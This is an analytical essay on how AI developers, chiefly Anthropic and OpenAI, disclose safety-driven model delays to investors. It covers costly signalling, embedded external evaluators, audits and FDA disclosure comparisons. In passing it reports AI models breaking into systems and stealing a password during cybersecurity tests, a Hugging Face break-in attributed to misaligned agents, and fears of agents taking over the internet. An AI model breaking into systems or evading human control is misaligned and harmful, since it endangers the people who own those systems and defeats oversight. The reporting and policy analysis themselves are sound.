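thezvi concludes from a close reading that Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in order to sound more like a normal company. In that reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will accept the rest of Amodei's proposals for slower development only if the whole industry does. An investor who had read the prospectus alone might have expected less caution than one who had also read Amodei's essays.

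On the day of the listing, Amodei gave investors a rough idea of how much Anthropic was holding back its pace. He told CNBC that AI helping to build AI is like a car that can go 200 miles an hour when the driver used to do 60. Anthropic had decided to drive at perhaps 90 and use the surplus to build models "in the right way". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), which reports the interview, also cites METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

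Twice the old speed would literally be 120 miles an hour, but Amodei was offering an analogy, so the mismatch doesn't prove much. Even by his own account, though, the company is moving faster than before, and "pacing" means speeding up less than it could. An investor who takes "pacing" to mean fewer new models than last year has probably misunderstood it.

### The one training delay in the prospectus

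According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed in its risk factors that it had postponed pre-training of a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights. It also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue.

Anthropic reported the delay as a past event but described its cost only as a possibility. That was probably accurate in October, because the training run wasn't due to start until November and its postponement couldn't yet have reduced sales. Anthropic could have estimated the later effect, but it gave no figure.

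The prospectus gave investors an approximate length for the delay and a reason for it. Details that would help them check either came five weeks later in Amodei's essay, which gave the original and new months and said the company was free to extend the delay. The essay also added alignment as a reason. This matters to investors because a company can expect to carry on as before once it fixes its security, but if it doubts it can align its next model, it may have a problem with every later model too. If alignment was already part of the reason when the prospectus took effect, investors weren't told the more worrying part of the explanation, but if managers raised the standard afterwards, there was no alignment reason to disclose at the time.

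Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and, after the listing, to a different audience as leadership on safety. The tone did change, but a risk factor is supposed to describe what could go wrong for shareholders, and a delay can be both prudent and bad for revenue. A better complaint is that the two accounts differed in detail, since people deciding whether to buy shares needed the dates more than the essay's readers did.

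Amodei instead disclosed the longer delay of Mythos on X, in a defence of the company's record that Constantin reported on 21 October, five days before the public filing. He estimated that the wait used up much of a several-month lead, which is the closest any of these companies has come to giving a cost figure. But the estimate is in time, and outsiders cannot convert a month of technical lead into revenue. None of the accounts discussed here reports that the prospectus included the estimate.

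thezvi lists all nine of his items. Besides Mythos and the Pentagon dispute, they included aggressive filtering of biology questions, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, support for export controls, support for California's SB 53, a policy essay, detailed safety reports, and a gift of 5 percent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund.

Only the gift is easy to price. At the $1.75 trillion the company was worth after its first day of trading,

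0.05 × $1.75 trillion = $87.5 billion.

That is more than twenty times the $3.75 billion estimated earlier for a three-month delay of a finished model. But the gift is philanthropy, and Anthropic can make it without holding back any release. The biology filter is a much better example of restraint. It presumably drives away some paying researchers every day, and Anthropic could measure part of that loss by counting the customers who complain or leave.

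### The 2026 incidents and the Pentagon

Anthropic was more specific about incidents than about delays. It described its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests as actual events, with details including the length of the sessions and the stolen password. It also reported that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its coding tool against roughly 30 targets and got into a few of them, according to NDTV Profit. Alphabet failed to make this kind of disclosure about the Google+ bug in 2018. Because Anthropic included these cases, its separate warning that models "could" gain access to other people's systems is unlikely to mislead anyone.

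Anthropic gave no figure for the cost of the tests and training it paused after the break-ins. The lost work was internal, and even Anthropic might not know whether the pause delayed any product.

Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff. It acknowledged that influential politicians and regulators had already criticised its views. The warning doesn't name President Trump. These details come from Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico.

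By then, Anthropic was already facing poor treatment in government purchasing. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, and in June announced on X that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Investors could learn more about what the refusal had cost Anthropic from that post than from a warning about possible retaliation.

The estimate that billions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk was a forecast, made before Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in a quarter. Much of the possible loss came from the government's response, which could scare off other customers, rather than from the $200 million contract. A useful disclosure would separate what Anthropic knowingly gave up when it refused the terms from what the government added as a penalty.

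### What a page count can show

Wang and Soni counted about 80 pages of risk factors in the 261-page main body of Anthropic's draft (about 31 percent), compared with 38 of 277 pages in SpaceX's prospectus (about 14 percent). The Associated Press and CBS News counted 93 of 335 pages in the version that Anthropic filed publicly (about 28 percent).

Reported page totals vary. A Los Angeles Times column puts the public version at 318 pages, while The New Republic describes a 400-page filing, possibly because they treated the accounts and attachments differently. Small differences in the percentages therefore aren't worth interpreting, though SpaceX's section is plainly much shorter.

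In Anthropic's filing, the risk factors take up nearly twice as much space as the 48 pages that describe the business. That length is some evidence of how many hazards Anthropic and its lawyers thought they should name, but it also depends on habit and fear of lawsuits. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. thezvi adds that much of the filing is repetitive.

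A longer section also doesn't show that a company delays more models or reports its delays more fully. Anthropic's count would still have been about 93 without the sentence about its postponed training run. SpaceX could have given investors useful information by adding a sentence about a delayed version of Grok, and its count would still have been about 38.

SpaceX's 38 pages of warnings also cover rockets and satellites, so fewer than 38 can be about AI. A fairer comparison would count the specific past events that each company reported about its models. Anthropic reported at least one delay and several incidents. The published comparisons with SpaceX give only page counts, so they don't show how many such events SpaceX reported.

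### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

The older publicly traded developers have warned investors about AI in general terms for years. Microsoft told shareholders in its 2018 annual report that AI algorithms could be flawed and that controversial uses could damage its brand. Alphabet warned in its report for the same year that AI products could raise ethical, technological and legal problems. By early 2024 Meta was telling investors that developing AI carried significant risks and might not benefit its business.

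None of those warnings would help an investor work out whether a particular model was late. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the same delay could get a paragraph in Anthropic's accounts and be too small to appear in Alphabet's, even if both companies were equally open. Shareholders who want to follow safety decisions at a large, diversified company will probably have to rely on its safety reports and its executives' remarks.

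Meta shareholders who followed the news could learn from Zuckerberg's remarks in September that the company had delayed a Muse model, but there is no public sign that Meta sent its investors a fuller explanation.

In the table, "not established" means that the accounts discussed here don't settle the point. The company may well have made such a statement.

| Company | General warning | "May delay" | Actual delay | Cost |
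| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Prospectus | Prospectus | One training run in the prospectus; Mythos on X; hold on general release in an essay | No dollar figure for a delay; for Mythos, part of a technical lead |
| OpenAI | Notice to investors in its former company | Charter promise to stop competing in some circumstances | Two training pauses, in company posts | Not established |
| Meta | Annual report | Not established | Muse, in Zuckerberg's remarks | Not established |
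| Alphabet | Annual report | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Microsoft | Annual report | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Prospectus | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Anthropic leads this table partly because of timing. It had to write a prospectus from scratch in the year when most of the known delays happened, and journalists then read it line by line, giving it much more attention than a routine quarterly report gets.

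### OpenAI and its private investors

OpenAI gave its early investors some of the bluntest warnings in the industry. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A company that kept this promise could lose most of its commercial value.

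A year later OpenAI set up a company that could take outside money, with a cap on what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and they signed agreements that the charter came before their financial returns. OpenAI later published a notice that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and that nobody could be sure what role money would play after artificial general intelligence arrived.

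Read literally, the notice covered any safety delay, because a donor has no claim to revenue. But it was so broad that investors couldn't tell whether OpenAI would hold back a model for a week or a decade, and large investors presumably didn't expect to lose everything. The notice mattered more as an early statement that the mission would come before profit if the two conflicted.

OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares in its October 2025 restructuring. This year it gave investors a forecast that revenue would triple between 2026 and 2027. Investors will judge the company by that forecast, despite what an older notice told them about donations.

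Investors could read about the August and September training pauses in OpenAI's public posts at the same time as everyone else. Those posts reported actual delays, with a stated cause and, for some of the August work, a length of two weeks. It isn't public whether large investors got an earlier call, an estimate of the cost or a revised forecast. In November, Altman told a New York Times conference that this was "a time where more caution, not less caution, is warranted", a general statement that didn't indicate a release date.

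Anthropic raised $26 billion in a private placement alongside its public offering, according to NPR. The buyers could read the public filing, but it is unknown what else, if anything, they heard about the hold on new models.

### The public benefit report

Anthropic also addresses shareholders through its *2026 Public Benefit Report*. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that the company has made significant progress towards its charter but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". She promises an honest accounting.

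Anthropic measures itself against five goals, which it lists on the web page for its *Public Benefit Report*. The goals are to solve the technical problems of AI safety, get safe practices adopted everywhere and backed by law, strengthen democracy, expand prosperity, and share the benefits of AI with everyone. None is about holding models back, but restraint could count towards the safety goal, which Anthropic describes as developing and deploying powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm.

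A long delay could make the company look worse on other goals. Suppose Anthropic withheld a model that helps doctors because it could also help someone make a weapon. The decision would serve the first goal, but fewer patients would benefit, so the company would fall behind on prosperity and shared benefits. A reader would need to know about the delay to understand why.

The foreword's early examples are benefits from using Claude, such as faster reports on an Ebola outbreak and new protein designs. In another example, defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public probably contributed to this benefit, because the restricted release gave some of those defenders a head start.

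Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that experts told the Associated Press the arrangements leave Anthropic wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. The company could narrow that leeway by listing when each delay or restriction longer than, say, two weeks began, why, and what ended it. It could leave out details that would help an attacker and still give readers a record to compare from year to year.

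The trust's closing commentary is about two pages long and follows the company's self-assessment. It is the natural place for the trustees to name a release they thought came too soon or a delay they had asked for.

### How critics and defenders read the filing

In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, columnist Michael Hiltzik counts 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's prospectus and contrasts them with the company's statement that it "cannot assure you" it will achieve that purpose. He compares Anthropic to Google, which promoted its "Don't be evil" motto when it went public in 2004 and settled two privacy cases with regulators within a decade. He concludes that readers can admire Anthropic's goals without counting on them.

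The disclaimer is a weaker reason for doubt than Google's record. Any company that promised investors a good outcome for humanity would risk lawsuits, so even a sincere company would have included the disclaimer. Google's record shows how a company behaved after its prospectus, when keeping to a principle cost money.

David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, criticised Anthropic to CBS News for asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. thezvi criticises the company's tone for nearly the opposite reason, saying that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Both may be right. Anthropic devotes a lot of space to warnings, but a reader could finish them without a clear idea of what would make the company stop.

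Anthropic's defenders can point out that it warned investors before they invested that its decisions might cost them money, and gave an example. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who is sceptical of the company's defence work, told NPR that Anthropic has done "a fairly good job" of analysing its models' capabilities and weaknesses and publishing at least some version of the results.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the founders and the trust had helped Anthropic hold back Mythos, but that the company felt it was ahead at the time. This is a reason not to infer too much from past delays, since investors don't yet have an example of Anthropic reporting a long delay while it was behind. Anthropic kept releasing models throughout the third quarter, when its models compared less well with OpenAI's.

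### Results still to come

Anthropic has not yet reported results as a listed company. It published its third-quarter figures in an amended prospectus before the listing, so its first results for public shareholders should cover the fourth quarter and appear in early 2027.

Those results may show little about what the delays cost. The postponed training run would have started in November and produced a model to sell some months later, so any lost revenue would fall mainly in 2027. The hold on general release could reduce revenue sooner, but the success of Opus 5.5 may hide the effect. thezvi expects an impressive quarter because of that model. Even if sales grow strongly, they might have grown faster without the hold.

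The earnings call should be more useful, because analysts will be able to ask Anthropic's executives when the withheld models would otherwise have gone on sale and whether the company's forecast assumed that date. The executives could decline to answer for competitive reasons. If they do answer, shareholders may get the first estimate of a safety delay's cost from a developer's own accounts.

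## Whether the disclosures can be believed

When executives tell analysts why a model is late, they are usually describing events that only the company can see. A developer that cares about safety could give the same answer as one that only wants to look careful. Outsiders can learn more from what a company gives up, if one that only wanted to look careful would not have made the same sacrifice.

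### When a delay is convincing

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would find it too expensive to copy. A delay meets this condition only if the gain from a reputation for caution falls between two costs:

sincere company's cost < gain if people believe it < insincere company's cost.

Outsiders can trust a delay as a sign of caution if only a careful developer would gain from it. Suppose two developers would each lose $4 billion in revenue by holding a model back for three months. The careful one thinks an early release would do $2 billion of harm, which it wants to avoid, so it counts the net cost of the delay as $2 billion. The careless one ignores the harm and counts the full $4 billion. If a reputation for caution is worth $3 billion in customers, staff and goodwill, the careful developer gains $1 billion by delaying and the careless one would lose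 $1 billion, so only the careful one delays. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* applies the same logic to governments, which can show that an issue matters to them by imposing sanctions that also hurt their own economies.

The condition fails if the reputation is worth more to a careless developer than the sales it gives up. Anthropic raised about $79.4 billion from its public offering, so a share price 6 percent higher would have brought in almost $4.8 billion more. A careless developer that expected such a gain would give up $4 billion in sales to get it. But this would be risky, because investors might just as easily mark the shares down for a late model.

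The condition also fails if the delay costs too little, which is a particular problem with AI models. A developer without enough chips to serve a new model can't earn the $4 billion by releasing it. If a careless developer could earn only $1 billion from the release, it would gain $2 billion by holding the model back and claiming it did so out of caution.

Suppose twelve developers have finished models. Six are careful and six are careless, and two of the careless ones are short of chips. All six careful developers delay release, and so do those two. Six of the eight delays are due to caution, so an outsider who sees a delay should be 75 percent confident that the developer is careful, up from 50 percent. If four of the careless developers were short of chips, the figure would be 60 percent. A delay during a chip shortage is still evidence of caution, but weaker evidence.

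It matters whether Anthropic had enough chips to sell Mythos Preview widely in April, because withholding the model would have cost the company less if it didn't. A shortage can also lower the cost of postponing a training run, since the freed chips can serve waiting customers. Anthropic's delay to January may therefore have cost it less than the same delay would cost a company with spare chips.

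### Four kinds of cost

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe four kinds of costly signal in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They took the scheme from research on international conflict. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, an academic paper on the same scheme, points out that wars can start when governments have no credible way to signal.

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Example |
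| --- | --- | --- |
| Tied hands | When it breaks a public promise | A published safety framework |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Control of board seats given to a trust |
| Installment costs | Over time, for as long as it keeps going | A delay that is still under way |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Safety research that also improves the product |

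A delay can move between these categories. While it lasts, the company loses sales every week, which is an instalment cost. If customers wait and then buy more than usual, the company recovers some of the money, and the cost turns out to be reducible. A delay that permanently loses customers to a rival costs more and is therefore more convincing, but outsiders may not know which kind of delay it was until a year later.

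A safety framework constrains a company only if the company loses something by breaking or rewriting it. Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February, and three months later investors valued the company at $965 billion, up from $380 billion. Revenue growth explains much of that rise, but Anthropic faced no visible penalty for the change.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger signal, because the founders gave up the right to choose most of the board and can't easily take it back. But thezvi thinks the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, which would weaken the signal.

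A warning in a prospectus that the company "may" delay models fits none of the four categories. It takes almost no effort to write and lowers the company's legal risk. Reporting an actual delay in the same document does tie the company's hands, because investors can sue if the report is false.

### The Toner paper

The last case study in *Decoding Intentions* is about how companies release language models. It contrasts Anthropic, which held back the first Claude, with OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT to enormous publicity, and treats Anthropic's wait as the more convincing sign of restraint. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board when it came out in October 2023.

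Sam Altman objected to a paper that Helen Toner, an OpenAI director, had co-written. According to the New York Times in November 2023, he told colleagues that the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating the company, and that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic research. Their dispute was part of the board crisis that followed within weeks.

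Altman was right that readers would give a director's criticism extra weight, because directors seldom praise a competitor at their own company's expense. But Toner could see inside only OpenAI, not Anthropic. If Anthropic had no product ready to sell in 2022, it gave up much less by delaying than it seemed to, and the paper's main example of restraint is weak for the same reason as a delay during a chip shortage.

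### Reasons to exaggerate restraint

Critics mention publicity most often as the motive. Tech Trenches declines to assign a motive itself, but cites an analysis which argued that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were meant to raise its valuation before the listing. Quartz interpreted Amodei's January essay on the dangers of AI partly as a "positioning statement".

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that investors reward restraint they can see, such as refusing the Pentagon, and ignore what happens in training. If so, companies have a reason to favor visible restraint. But the valuations it cites rose along with Anthropic's revenue, so they can't show how much investors paid for restraint.

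The evidence about hiring is better because it comes from the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in it. He presents this as a way to spread good habits. It also means a reputation for caution attracts staff, who are among the industry's scarcest resources. thezvi adds that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic might name a safety practice for that reason alone.

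The third motive is to secure regulation that burdens rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit itself. He replied that the company has tried to put caution before speed and prudence before profit. His proposals for a federal law offer some support for this, because they would leave states free to go further in most areas and would not let companies escape liability for harm just by obeying the law. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably have asked for a single national standard and a shield against lawsuits. But Anthropic can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a small competitor can, so the rules could help it even if that isn't why Amodei wants them.

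### Reasons to play it down

Companies about to sell shares don't want to look slow. In September, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince investors that their growth justified unprecedented spending, while assuring regulators that they were being prudent. It expected both companies to swing between optimism and caution in public. Anthropic sounds less willing to give up revenue in its prospectus than Amodei does in his essays.

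Lawsuits give developers another reason to stay silent. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but any developer can see the risk of announcing that it delayed a model because the model misbehaved. A plaintiff would learn from the announcement that the company knew of the problem, and when. But a company accused of putting growth before safety has a reason to publicise every delay, so the suit could make OpenAI either more or less open about them.

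The evidence is clearest for political retaliation. In February, Hegseth called Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology the same day. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Judge Rita Lin blocked both measures in late March and found they were probably retaliation for protected speech. A second designation survived an appeal and was still in force in June. Trump also rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed in September. A developer that wants government contracts may prefer to describe a safety delay as routine testing.

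These motives differ by audience, so outsiders can roughly judge how believable a statement is by considering whom it was written for. A company trying to sell shares has little to gain by telling buyers that its next model will be late. Anthropic's mention of the postponed run in its prospectus is therefore more believable than the same claim in an essay for people who worry about AI.

### An essay and a release ten days apart

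In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and thezvi judged it clearly the best model then available.

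The essay doesn't rule out the release of Opus 5.5, though the two appear to conflict. Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take adequate time to make models safe and outside evaluators confirm this, not that training or technical progress halts. Opus 5.5 must have been nearly finished when the essay appeared, and cancelling it would have done little to slow the next model. However, Anthropic didn't announce its first team with employee-like access until October, so the new kind of outside confirmation wasn't yet in place when Opus 5.5 went on sale.

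The pace of development inside the company is a better test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz of the thezvi blog, reports estimates that METR published in November. Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times that rate. METR thought AI's contribution to the research explained most of the increase. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei published his essay while METR was still working on the estimates. Most of the speed-up must have come before the essay, so the figures can't show that he broke his word, but they do indicate how much he would have to slow development just to return to last year's pace.

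According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone don't clearly show an acceleration, which becomes visible only when the models Anthropic uses internally are included. So a company can delay a release while its research speeds up, and customers see caution when development is moving fastest. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, responding to the essay, similarly thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

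Anthropic's later decision to postpone a training run is better evidence that Amodei meant what he wrote, because it affects development directly. But he hasn't said what rate of progress would be slow enough. In November he proposed legal speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Until such a limit has a number, a company can claim to be pacing itself at almost any speed.

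### The case against slowing alone

Anthropic committed on its own to only the first of the three steps in Amodei's plan, the embedded evaluators. The second step requires other companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and the third requires an understanding with authoritarian governments such as China's. Amodei doesn't want Anthropic to slow down substantially on its own.

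As when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, the reasoning is that less careful rivals would carry on. A developer that stopped alone would also lose its lead, and with it much of its influence over how competitors behave. Amodei calls that influence a "race to the top" and says it works better for the company in front, though it still works to some extent from behind. Slowing alone could therefore leave less careful people in charge of equally powerful models.

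thezvi objects that Anthropic also encourages the race it wants to make safer, since a fast, successful developer gives its competitors a reason to hurry. If influence works from second place too, staying first is less important than the argument needs it to be. He also thinks the United States is further ahead of China than Amodei allows. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, likewise argues that two American companies dominate the frontier and China is too far behind for a slowdown to cost the West its lead. These objections are fairly strong against the argument about China and weaker against the one about OpenAI, which could overtake Anthropic within a single release.

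Amodei wants to keep the lead over China through restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against copying a model by training on its answers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China's state-run Global Times saw the plan as an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto. That reaction makes the third of his three steps harder to achieve, and a developer that waits for it could wait indefinitely.

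Conditional promises are also weak signals. In June, Anthropic said it would pause if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches calls this a pledge that Anthropic never has to keep, because at least one competitor will always refuse. The condition may be sensible, but the promise requires nothing of Anthropic until its competitors meet that condition, so a careless company could make the same promise just as easily.

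Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should set its own pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Amodei has written that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, so the two disagree less about whether laws are needed than about how far to trust Amodei until those laws exist.

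### What an embedded evaluator could check

To confirm that safety caused a delay, someone outside the company's control needs to know when the safeguards were ready and when everything else was. Tests of the finished model can't supply those dates. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI testing organization Apollo Research, argues that such tests come too late even to judge safety, because the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Those risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo Research says that testing the final version couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in.

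An evaluator working in the developer's offices can see more. It could read the launch plan written before the safety finding, check whether enough chips were available, and ask engineers what they were waiting for. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out the pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and tools similar to those Anthropic's own risk staff use. They can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can redact material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture,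 and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access too. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organizations, which will examine narrower questions.

| Developer | Evaluator | Staff and length | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | METR | Six people; ongoing access promised | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
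| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control |
| OpenAI | METR | Not established | Alignment and monitoring in its largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks | The quality of its internal alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Not established | Analysis of models during training |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. The company calls this a first phase and expects deeper engagements later, so it may still keep the promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one useful protection, Apollo's right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI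 placed on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for its own staff.

None of the four OpenAI assessments is about why or when the company releases a model. They could reveal a fault that should delay a release, but they probably won't confirm the cause of a delay that OpenAI announces. The accounts discussed here don't describe embedded evaluators at Google, Meta or xAI.

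METR's position at Anthropic is more promising. Its team had employee-like access from mid-October, before the training run was originally due to start, so it may have seen the schedule before it changed. METR does not appear to have publicly confirmed the November date. Doing so would answer one of the main objections to Anthropic's account.

Secrecy could still make the disclosures hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This was a separate project that began before the pledge, but a delay would raise similar problems because information about training schedules and chip supplies is also valuable to competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes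 of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable defence, but readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

METR has shown some independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This matters because Anthropic's policy can require a delay after the pace of progress roughly doubles, depending on what its rivals have.

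Six people can't examine everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs compares the arrangement unfavourably with bank supervision, which uses larger, rotating teams. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. That is a serious problem for a review of the whole company, but a smaller one for a review of a single delay, which two people with the right documents could probably complete in a week.

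### Auditors, dated records, whistleblowers and ratings

An external auditor could make the same check less often and for more companies. At the end of each year, it would compare each company's public statements about delays with its internal plans and report any that didn't match. thezvi worries that companies could satisfy an audit on paper without changing anything. That would be harder if the auditor checked dates instead of judging the company's safety culture, but the check would work only if the company had recorded its dates honestly.

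A developer could make its claims about safety delays more credible by recording its plans before it knows the test results. For each major model, it would write down the planned release date, the chips it has reserved and the safeguards it still needs. It would then give the document to the auditor, or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters the text. If the model is later delayed, the developer can reveal the document and anyone can check it against the code. A developer could cheat by recording an impossibly early date, so that an ordinary schedule would look like a safety delay. An auditor could catch this by comparing several years of planned dates with actual ones, including for models that had no safety problem.

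Whistleblowers can expose a false claim, but their silence is only weak evidence that a claim is true. If a chief executive says a model was ready in May, hundreds of people may know whether it was, and any of them could contradict him. They may stay quiet even if he is wrong, because they have shares and careers to protect. At OpenAI, the disputed dismissal of three safety employees makes silence even harder to interpret.

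Independent ratings mostly measure what companies write. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, when the company replaced some numerical limits with looser ones, and to 1.7 a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also reports that the odds on a prediction market that Anthropic's policy would ever lead to a pause fell from about a third to 2 percent by June 2026. The ratings and the market both reflected Anthropic's weaker written commitments, but neither could have predicted the November delay, which Anthropic chose though no rule required it. A rating agency would need access to the company's plans to determine how long that delay really was.

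## Whether disclosure changes oversight

An investor can read about a delayed model without anyone making the next model safer. For disclosure to improve oversight, four things have to be true:

1. The information is specific enough to act on.
2. It reaches someone with power over the decision.
3. That person wants more caution than management does.
4. They can act in time.

AI developers haven't been reporting delays long enough to test this argument on AI alone. The best evidence comes from medicines and mining, where researchers could compare what companies told investors with what a regulator had found.

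### What drug companies left out

When the US Food and Drug Administration decides not to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why. For years these letters were confidential, so investors knew only what the company chose to announce. A developer that withholds an AI model is in a similar position, because it knows what the tests found and writes the public explanation.

Peter Lurie and five FDA colleagues examined 61 of these letters, sent between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided the letters into 687 statements and looked for each one in the company's press release. Only 93 statements, or 14 percent, had a match, according to Gaffney's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (2015). Seven letters noted higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned this. The BMJ's *The many problems of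 the research enterprise* (2015) adds that 11 of the letters had no press release.

Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, objected that the researchers hadn't considered which statements were material. They also pointed out that the FDA had wanted to publish the letters for years, so its employees weren't neutral. The materiality objection is fair for the 14 percent figure, since the average letter contained eleven statements and many were probably minor. It is much less convincing for the deaths, or for the 32 letters that called for a new clinical trial, which can take years. Thirteen of those 32 letters had no matching statement in a press release.

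A later study suggests that a stock market listing makes companies more open, but still not open enough. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 letters in which the FDA declined to review an application. Companies listed in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, while private companies disclosed one of 35, and the company that disclosed it was preparing to list. Companies of all kinds disclosed only 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons for refusing. Large companies gave at least one reason for one of 51 letters, compared with 10 of 51 for small companies, perhaps because one drug matters less to a large company.

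The pattern probably applies to AI, though these percentages don't. It suggests that OpenAI would say more about its delays after listing, and that Alphabet would say less than Anthropic about a delay of the same length. AI developers can be even vaguer than drug companies were, because no American regulator has a letter that could contradict them. But there are only a few leading AI developers, and reporters and researchers watch them much more closely than they watch most drug companies.

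The FDA now promptly releases rejection letters with company names included and trade secrets removed, which it says gives investors "complete context". BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures* reports that experts question whether helping investors is the agency's job. Still, the practice shows that a regulator can publish a safety finding without revealing trade secrets.

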